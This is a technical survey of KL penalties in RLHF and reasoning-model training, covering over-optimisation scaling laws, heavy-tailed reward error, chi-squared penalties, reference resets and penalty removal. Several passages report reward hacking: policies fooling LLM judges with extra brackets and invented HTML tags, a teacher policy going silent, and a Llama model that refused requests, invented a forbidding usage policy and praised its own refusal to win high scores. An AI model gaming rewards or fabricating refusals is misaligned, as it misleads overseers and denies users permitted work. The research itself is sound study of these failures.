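Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and asking people to judge them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.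 Finally, they optimised against a proxy and tracked both its score and the gold reward. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gold reward well:

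$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The paper calls them α and β, but they are unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how soon over-optimisation starts to reverse the gain. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, it peaks at 20 nats and is back to its starting level at 148 nats.

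Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results at 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they were more robust to optimisation. Despite their difference in size, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error alone does not explain why the gold reward eventually falls. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. The researchers attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and continue to do so well after extra length stops helping.

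Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve from reinforcement learning to DPO-style methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

### A penalty that works like early stopping

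Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty, then varied the penalty in a separate test. Penalised and unpenalised policies had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, so the penalty did not steer the policy toward better responses. A larger penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same gold reward curve. The penalty did raise the *proxy* score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores.

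In this experiment, the KL penalty helped about as much as stopping training early. A developer still has to choose β or a stopping point without seeing the gold reward.

Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be especially sensitive to training settings. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves from the previous policy, which slows drift even when β is zero. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar gold reward, so the number of nats that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

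Early stopping can do better than the penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector for reward exploitation that developers can use to decide when to stop training. On two datasets, with GPT-4 as the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model stopped this way beat one trained with a KL penalty. The paper's explanation is that the penalty also restricts useful changes.

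### Newer experiments with different values of β

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. Their gold reward model had 8 billion parameters, and their proxy was the same size as the policy. They tried six values of the KL penalty weight β from 0 to 0.2 and chose 0.01 because it gave the best final results. With that value, the policy's summaries beat human-written ones 15.7% of the time before reinforcement learning. The win rate reached 55.8% during training but had fallen to 21.0% by the end.

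The penalty was too weak to hold the policy where gold reward peaked, at a KL divergence of around 100 nats from the reference model. At β = 0.01, the penalty for that divergence is only 1 point of reward. At β = 0.001, gold reward collapsed. Larger values of β kept the policy closer to the reference model but also limited how much it improved.

The outcome depended heavily on the model and the task. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B's win rate fell from 37.8% to 26.9%, even with the best β from the sweep. On the Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B reached 89.9% with an untuned β of 0.01.

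In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against small language models acting as judges, with a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve performance, so they left it out by default.

β doesn't have to stay fixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a notable improvement from lowering it in stages, though periodically resetting the reference model worked better still.

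### Distance and direction

Ono and colleagues argue that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, derives much the same point from the closed-form optimum. If the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, only the proxy reward determines which one the optimal policy favors. When the proxy gives a higher score to the worse of two equally probable summaries, a penalty can reduce how strongly the policy favors that summary but can't make it favor the better one.

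The same is true of a faulty verifier. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer to each problem and one particular wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. Since both accepted answers earned the same reward, the KL-regularised optimum would keep that share at 12.8% for every β.

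Training didn't follow the optimum, because all the problems share the same network weights. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%, since updates on the other 63 problems made that answer less likely. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the average share rose to 16.0%, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%.

Ono and colleagues address this by adjusting the direction of each update. Training makes a response more or less likely depending on the sign of its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Their method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip that sign. It then gives less weight to responses whose sign flips easily, and reverses the update for those whose sign flips most easily.

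| Training on Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | Final win rate | Best win rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.7% | |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 21.0% | 55.8% |
| KL penalty and sign-based weighting | 60.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO | 49.2% | 52.3% |

A judge from another model family also scored the sign-weighted policy above the penalty-only policy, at 43.7% against 13.3%. However, the researchers used the gold reward to choose the settings for every method, which a developer couldn't do in practice. The advantage was also smaller with the larger Qwen model, at 91.2% against 89.9%. Sign weighting doesn't replace the penalty, because it also collapsed at β = 0.001.

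### Correcting the reward instead

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) objects that constraining the policy suppresses useful improvement and doesn't correct the mistaken objective. Wang, Liu and Blanchet prefer to change the reward and drop the explicit KL penalty.

One way to reduce exploitation of the reward is to lower uncertain scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious reward from a model in which an adversary can shift probability toward lower scores but is penalized for doing so. If a response's score is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the cautious reward is μ − σ²/(2κ), where κ sets the strength of the adversary's penalty. At κ = 0.5, two responses with a mean score of 2 and variances of 0.1 and 1 would get 1.9 and 1.0. κ needn't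 equal the KL coefficient β, because κ adjusts for errors in the reward while β limits how far the policy moves.

An overly cautious method can do worse than ordinary PPO. Wang and colleagues tested a standard method that maximises the worst plausible reward, and its gold reward peaked at 0.79, compared with 1.20 for PPO. Their method instead minimises the worst plausible regret, which is how far the policy's reward falls short of the best policy's under the same reward function. It reached a gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for group relative policy optimisation.

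These are peak values, so they don't show how well the final policies performed. As the assumed uncertainty grows, the regret-minimising policy approaches a uniform distribution over all possible responses, nearly all of which are gibberish. A KL-penalised policy reverts to the reference model instead, which is a reason to keep an anchor.

Developers can also update the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts, under simplifying assumptions, that dividing the same total distance d among k freshly trained reward models adds b·d·ln k to the final gold reward. Ono and colleagues tried a similar method, retraining the reward model on the policy's recent outputs. With the ordinary KL penalty, this raised the final win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, though they ran it only once.

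### Rare responses with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence can still leave much room for exploitation when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.) In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, so extreme values are not very rare.

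Suppose a policy copies the reference model, except that it raises the total probability of responses with a reward above t to c/t. Because a share c/t of its responses now earn at least t, its average reward rises by about c or more. If p_t is the reference model's probability of exceeding t, the cost is approximately

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{p_t}$$

As t increases, c/t falls in inverse proportion to t. If the tail is heavy, −ln p_t grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero. The table below gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by at least 100 points under a heavy tail and a light one.

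| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL in nats, heavy tail (p_t = t⁻³) | KL in nats, light tail (p_t = e⁻ᵗ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.7 | 99.7 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 0.003 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.00001% | 0.0000045 | 100 |

If true quality is light-tailed, the policy's average true quality must approach the reference model's as the KL divergence goes to zero, so practically all the extra reward is error.

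The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the bottom row, the reference model gives the high-reward responses a probability of 10⁻²⁷, so a policy that learns from its own samples would never come across one. Kwa and colleagues also expect both the reward and the KL divergence to usually grow when β is fixed. They are more worried about a cap on the divergence, or a controller that holds it at a target. A policy at the cap can still increase its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may sacrifice quality elsewhere to stay within the limit.

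The scores from current reward models don't appear to have heavy tails. The researchers used the open reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

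If the reward is bounded, a small KL divergence from the reference model cannot produce an arbitrarily large gain in expected reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, such as a verifier's, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a gain of at most 0.1. But clipping a naturally unbounded reward can create other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

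Light-tailed errors guarantee success only if they are also independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that true utility then grows without limit as β approaches zero, as long as utility has no upper bound. Real errors evidently aren't independent, since Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Suppose a reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses but makes large random errors on middling ones. Even if those errors average zero, the highest scores can all go to middling responses, and strong optimisation then brings quality back to the average.

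### Chi-squared and other penalties

One reply to the heavy-tail result is to use a divergence that charges more for rare responses. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1$$

Suppose the reference model gives a certain answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model overrates that answer by 1 point but scores everything else correctly. The root-mean-square error on the reference model's outputs is 0.01. If the policy gives that answer half the time, its average error is 0.5, fifty times the reference model's root-mean-square error. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is a modest 3.9 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 2,500.

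Tang and colleagues prove a general version of this. The average reward error under the policy is at most the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution times √(1 + χ²), which is 50 in the example. The KL penalty doesn't appear in this bound, so the penalty can help only by keeping the policy from moving far. A similar inequality limits the gain in reward to √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. This rules out Kwa and colleagues' construction whenever that standard deviation is finite, as it is for the heavy tail in the table.

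With a chi-squared penalty, the ratio of the optimal policy's probability for a response to the reference model's rises linearly with the reward, rather than exponentially as it does with a KL penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) combines the two penalties in a variant of DPO and gives theoretical guarantees against over-optimisation when training on a fixed dataset. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends the theory to a broader family of divergences that includes both.

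*Correlated Proxies* (2024) implements the KL term for language models by putting the k3 estimator in the loss, where its gradient is close to that of the forward KL. The paper's results therefore don't compare chi-squared with a correctly implemented reverse KL. A chi-squared penalty strongly discourages useful answers that the reference model rarely gives. If the trained model moves entirely to an answer that the reference model gives once in 22,000 tries, the KL divergence is 10 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 22,000. A chi-squared penalty may therefore suit a chatbot better than a model searching for rare correct proofs.

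### A reference model that only imitates people

The reference model only approximates the people who wrote its training data, so it is an imperfect standard for the KL penalty. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a model while doing things that people would never do.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator scores very well on the measure its training minimises. A policy that takes the action half the time has a KL divergence of 1.6 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the people.

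The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program capable of predicting human actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler programs count for more. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts people well, and write a twin that makes the same predictions until some new kind of event occurs. From then on, the twin predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward.
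2. The twin needs only a little extra code, mainly to describe the event and the reward and to search for a high-reward policy. If this takes Δ bits, the twin's weight is 2^−Δ times the original's.
3. Until the event occurs, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of human data can change the ratio between their weights.
4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about 2^−Δ. A policy can switch to that behaviour at a total cost of about Δ bits, however long it then continues.

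At 100 bits, for example, the whole switch adds about 69 nats of KL divergence. More training data helps only because simple new events become scarcer, which happens extremely slowly.

No computer could run an idealised imitator of this kind. The theorem also shows only that a high-reward policy with a small KL penalty exists, and such a policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour. Cohen and colleagues therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. A hard limit kept the policy's KL divergence from Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats over the whole 256-token episode.

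With a KL divergence of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the sentiment model gave a neutral score of 0.5. Nearly all the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once both sides were silent, Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the policy produced this behavior only part of the time. GPT-3.5 judged Mixtral's own teacher better than the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat policy in 84.7%.

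A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to an event that happens about once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers are persistently silent even that often. This is a guess, since they didn't check Mixtral's training data, which may well contain broken transcripts with empty turns. They also acknowledge that they didn't confirm the theorem's link between simplicity and high reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. Still, the experiment is good evidence that KL divergence per token can be misleading. When the researchers made episodes longer without raising the 20-nat limit, empty replies became more common, even though the divergence per token fell.

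Their proposed fix keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference model to a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If the true description of human behaviour is among those hypotheses, a policy is at least as far from this imitator as from the people it imitates, so limiting the policy's divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people. The imitator's probabilities generally add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. An ensemble of models might approximate one, but the researchers are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

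They also reject replacing the KL limit with a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between probabilities. Under that limit, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect model of people. A KL limit at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference model stays impossible.

### KL as a cheap hedge

A more modest, practical defence of the penalty is that it prevents some gross failures with little overhead. It needs no extra human labels and no estimate of where the reward is wrong. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most systems that train on human preferences still used it as of 2026, while many other regularisers were used in one paper and dropped in the next. The collapse at β = 0.001 in Ono and colleagues' experiment suggests that more sophisticated methods still need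 the penalty.

Even this limited protection can fail when the policy has drifted far from the reference model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses models that can decline to answer and lose reward for mistakes. Such a model may end up declining almost everything, and then the gradients of both the reward and the penalty shrink towards zero. Suppose the reference model answers half the time. When the policy answers 10% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of answering is 0.20. When the policy answers 0.1% of the time, the divergence has risen to 0.69 nats, near its maximum, but the gradient is only 0.007, so the penalty hardly pulls the policy back.

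### When the policy judges its own answers

If a model grades its own answers, every update can change the reward as well as the policy, so the closed-form optimum applies only to the current round's scores. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In each round, the policy scores each answer by how often it currently gives it, then moves to the optimum for those scores. At β = 1, the probability of B settles at 32% from any starting point. At β = 0.25, it settles at 1% if it started below about 60%, and at 96% if it started above. A strong enough penalty leaves a single outcome here, while a weak one lets the model's initial preference reinforce itself, whether or not it is right. Self-play systems such as R-Zero, which use the model's own majority votes as answer keys, run a similar risk.

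A penalty on the model's answers also doesn't directly constrain how it grades them. The model could become a more lenient judge while its answers stay close to the reference model's, unless the developers also penalise drift in its judgements. They can avoid this by using a frozen copy of the model as the judge, which keeps the reward function fixed. But the frozen copy probably shares many of the policy's misconceptions, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

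Liu, Yu and colleagues kept the judge separate from the policy, but the policy still learned to exploit it. Some of their judges reasoned before giving a score and had learned from the gold judge's reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against one of these judges also earned high scores from the gold judge. It did so by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a self-assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This worked even though the researchers had added a rule to the judging prompt to guard against manipulative outputs. It also worked on a public creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

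In this case, the gold score rose along with the proxy score, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem, though anyone who read the refusals would have seen it immediately. Gao and colleagues' method works only if the gold judge doesn't miss the same flaws as the proxy, and a model that grades itself has no such outside check.

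## Resetting or removing the reference model in reasoning training

The case for a KL penalty is strongest when the reward comes from a learned model, because a reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data. A verifier that checks final answers against an answer key remains just as accurate when the reasoning before them is unusual. In 2025, several developers of reasoning models concluded that the penalty was no longer useful and removed it. Others kept it but periodically replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

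### How a fixed reference can cap capability

Suppose a verifier gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to all others, and the reference model solves a certain problem with probability p. Adding up the closed-form optimum over all correct responses gives the optimal policy's success rate:

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

The optimal policy's success rate on a problem exceeds one half only if the reference model's success rate, p, is above roughly exp(−1/β). This threshold is about 1 in 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 1 in 485 million at β = 0.05. On problems where p is below the threshold, the optimal policy still usually fails, and more training can't help.

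A small β can matter more than these low thresholds suggest. At a success rate of 1 in 22,000, a system that samples 16 responses at a time would have to visit a problem about 1,400 times to expect one correct answer, so training would probably end before the penalty in the formula became the obstacle. But the formula assumes that the policy can make correct responses more likely without changing anything else. A real network learns general habits, such as writing longer solutions or checking its results, and these change the probability of nearly every token. In a response of 20,000 tokens, an average shift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 20 nats. At β = 0.05, that gives a penalty of 1 point, equal to the reward for a correct answer.

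The penalty also tends to gain influence as the policy improves. When every sampled response to a problem is correct, group relative policy optimisation gives each one an advantage of zero, so only the penalty, which this method adds directly to the loss, affects the update for that problem. It pulls the policy back toward the reference model, which solved the problem less often. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows the share of such problems rising throughout training.

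### Systems that dropped the penalty

The DAPO system has no KL term. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems and reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition. DeepSeek's earlier run from the same base model had reached 47% with twice as many training steps. The developers briefly justify dropping the term by saying that a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. This is more an observation than an argument, since that divergence can include useless or harmful changes as well as useful ones.

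The results also don't show how much removing the KL term contributed. The paper traces the improvement from 30% for a basic version of group relative policy optimisation to 50% for the full system through five changes, and removing the KL term isn't one of them. The largest gain, 8 points, came with the last change, which discards problems where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

DAPO still uses clipping, a different limit inherited from PPO, which stops rewarding an update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value under the policy that generated the batch. The usual limit is 20% in either direction. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28% so that rare tokens can become common faster, which slows the loss of variety. Clipping controls how fast the model drifts, but it doesn't limit the total drift because the comparison point moves with every new batch. A token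 that starts at a probability of 0.01 could pass 0.9 after about 19 batches without exceeding the 28% limit.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a better argument for removal: unlike a reward model, a rule-based verifier doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation the reference model needs. The researchers therefore set β to zero throughout, and their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the same competition after 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

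However, their argument covers only one of the penalty's functions. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep the text varied and coherent, and checking the final answer doesn't ensure either.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that training can remain stable without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They used no KL term in the reward or the loss, and no bonus for variety. Reward and response length rose steadily at every size, although length fluctuated in the largest model. On three benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter model beat DeepSeek's run from the same base model in a tenth of the training steps.

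That comparison changes the algorithm and the data along with the penalty, so the speed-up can't be attributed solely to removing the penalty. Hu and colleagues also updated the policy only once on each batch of fresh samples, which avoids the instability of learning from outdated responses. A system that reuses its samples might need more constraint on its updates. Later systems still removed the KL term. *UloRL* (2025), which describes training with very long outputs, takes this change directly from DAPO.

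### Training with and without a penalty

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann and colleagues, directly compares training with and without a KL penalty. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. In half the runs, an answer key determined correctness. In the other half, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, given the correct answer, scored each response from 1 to 5.

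| Source of the correctness reward | Policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Answer key | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the answer key, the penalty lowered the smaller, 0.5-billion-parameter model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without a penalty. The policies had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers didn't tune β for these experiments, so a smaller value might have hurt the smaller model less. They also ran the larger model only once per setting.

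Even in the runs with an answer key, the reward didn't depend only on correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues, like many developers, also rewarded correct formatting, with up to 3 points for formatting and 2 for the right answer. Without regularisation, the smaller model concentrated on the formatting. On harder competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without a penalty improved at every difficulty level for the first 250 steps. Between steps 250 and 1,000, its score rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth of problems but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. So an accurate verifier doesn't guarantee that training will improve the abilities the developers most want.

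### What open-weight developers used by 2026

By 2026 the penalty was disappearing from training for agents, which take many steps and use tools. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5, a large Chinese open-weight model, removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI used neither a penalty nor a reference model for its Kimi models from K2 to K3. Ackermann and colleagues, however, list Kimi K2 among the models whose developers kept the penalty. They list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among those whose developers dropped it.

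Lambert and his co-authors tested a small KL penalty while developing TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set its coefficient β to 0 in the final version.

The main concern in these systems is instead divergence between the policy being trained and the version that generated the samples. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, and the policy may change while a long episode is still running. In TMax, instability was absent in episodes under five turns and increased once they passed ten. Developers now often limit this divergence. DPPO estimates it for each token and excludes tokens from the update where it is too large. GLM-5 and the Kimi models use similar filters.

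Like PPO's clipping, these filters compare the policy with a very recent copy of itself. They can prevent a bad update, but they don't keep the policy close to human writing. A model could change its vocabulary completely over thousands of updates without triggering them.

### Moving the reference instead of removing it

Some developers found that they still needed the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that DAPO's techniques and a change to the sampling temperature slowed the decline in variety, but a KL penalty worked better and was more stable. The penalty also helped keep the policy from overfitting to spurious rewards. As training went on, however, the KL term came to dominate the loss, and the policy's updates shrank.

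The remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent snapshot of the policy and clear the optimiser's running averages. The divergence between the two models falls to zero at each reset, so the policy can move again. ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs, introduced this technique and reset the reference when the reward had stopped improving.

The closed-form optimum shows what repeated resets do to the anchor. Let π₀ be the original reference model, and suppose that each round trains to convergence with the same reward. Round k starts from the result of round k − 1, so

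$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting the same formula for each earlier policy multiplies the exponential factors together. After T rounds,

$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T r(x,y)/\beta} = \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/T)}$$

This is the optimum for a single round with the original reference and a KL coefficient of β/T, so ten rounds at β = 0.5 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.05.

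The original β therefore no longer limits how far the model can move from the human-trained starting point. In a single round, the optimal policy must score at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's penalty can't exceed 1, so its KL divergence from the reference model can't exceed 1/β. After T rounds, the limit on its divergence from the starting point rises to T/β.

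The next table uses the earlier example, in which the original model assigns a probability of 0.1 to B, the rewarded answer. Each round uses β = 1.

| Round | Probability of B | KL from the previous round's policy (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 2.30 |

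In this example, the logged divergence from the current reference would never exceed 0.12 nats, even as the policy almost stops giving the original model's preferred answer. To monitor total drift, a developer has to keep the original model and measure the divergence from it as well.

In theory, the original model still influences the policy even after unlimited resets. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the policy approaches the original model restricted to its correct responses, with their relative proportions unchanged. If the original model wrote nine correct solutions in plain English for every one in a private shorthand, the final policy would keep that ratio.

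Real training doesn't reach these optima exactly, which makes resets riskier than the formula implies. Suppose that by the end of a round the policy uses an odd phrase 100 times as often as the reference model does, for reasons unrelated to the reward. With a fixed reference, the policy incurs a penalty of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, each time the phrase appears, which keeps pushing it back toward the reference. After a reset the penalty is zero, because the new reference uses the phrase as often as the policy does. A smaller β with the original reference would weaken the penalty but not remove it.

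If the reward differs between rounds, the exponent in the formula also changes and contains the sum of all the rewards used so far. In iterated self-rewarding, where the policy helps produce those rewards, a mistake in one round would carry over into every later round.

### Why resets can beat a smaller β

If resets only lowered the effective β, a developer could skip them and choose a smaller β from the start. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries. They used a learned reward model, with a larger one as the standard of quality, so their experiments bear on reasoning only indirectly. They reset the reference model every 200 steps in most runs and compared the summaries with reference summaries.

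| Model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They then compared resets with the single runs that should be equivalent in theory. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should, by the formula, match one run at β = 0.06. The two Pythia 1B runs reached roughly the same score from the reward model they were optimising, but true quality was clearly higher with resets. No other fixed β matched the resets either.

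In another run, the researchers kept the original reference and set the coefficient to β/i in stage i, which gives each stage the same optimum as the corresponding round of resets. This schedule still performed worse than resets, which is evidence against the idea that resets help mainly by keeping the KL term from dominating, because a smaller or decaying β would also do that.

In their explanation, the gradient grows sharply and the reward climbs after each reset. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles into a *flat* region, where small random changes to its weights hardly affect the reward. In the experiments, the reward model also became more accurate on the policy's own summaries during this phase. The next reset then keeps the policy near that region. Decaying β doesn't do this, because the penalty still pulls the policy toward the original model.

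The link between flatness and accuracy depends on the assumption that true quality changes gradually. Suppose two summaries are so similar that their true rewards can differ by at most 0.5, but the reward model scores them 2 points apart. People would prefer the better one at most 62% of the time, while the reward model predicts 88%. A policy on a sharp peak of the reward produces many such pairs, so a sharp peak is a sign of error. The formal proof applies to continuous actions with normally distributed noise, and the researchers acknowledge that text doesn't fit these conditions. Flatness also wouldn't protect against a reward model that is wrong over a wide, flat region.

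To test the explanation more directly, Ackermann and colleagues dropped the reference model and penalised the squared size of the gradient, which steers training toward flat regions. With the answer key, this *gradient regularisation* raised accuracy on GSM8K to 56.2% for the smaller model and 75.7% for the larger one. With the judge, it raised accuracy to 41.0% and 67.8%. All four results were better than those with the KL penalty or no penalty. The method added little computation. In their experiments on competition problems, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

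These results support the flatness explanation more than they support resets as a general remedy. On AlpacaFarm's general instructions, resets did about as well as an ordinary KL penalty for two model sizes and worse for a third (49.2% against 52.8%). Resets also made no consistent difference to DPO. The researchers suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid.

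The experiments put the KL penalty in the loss, where the popular k3 estimator has a gradient close to that of the forward KL. The β/T formula assumes the reverse KL, so the runs meant to be equivalent may not have had exactly the same optimum. Ackermann and colleagues also didn't try resets with an answer key, so it remains unclear whether flatness explains ProRL's success.

### What removal permits in the working

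A verifier that checks only the final answer does not directly constrain the reasoning before it. Sullivan and Koller prove that reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward therefore permits unbounded language drift, measured as the KL divergence from human language to the model.

The proof constructs a policy that drifts as far as one likes without losing reward:

1. Imagine an extreme policy that writes the working people would be least likely to write and then gives the right answer.
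2. Mix it with the starting model, giving the extreme policy a weight of n/(n + 1) and the starting model the rest.
3. As n increases, the expected reward never falls below the starting model's, because the extreme policy always answers correctly.
4. Meanwhile, the probability of any ordinary working shrinks toward zero, so the divergence from human language grows without limit.

Sullivan and Koller count any sequence of models as a training run if its reward never falls, so each mixture is the end of a valid run. The theorem therefore shows what the reward allows, but they note that it doesn't show what training will do. In practice, reinforcement learning seems to favour solutions close to the starting policy even without a penalty.

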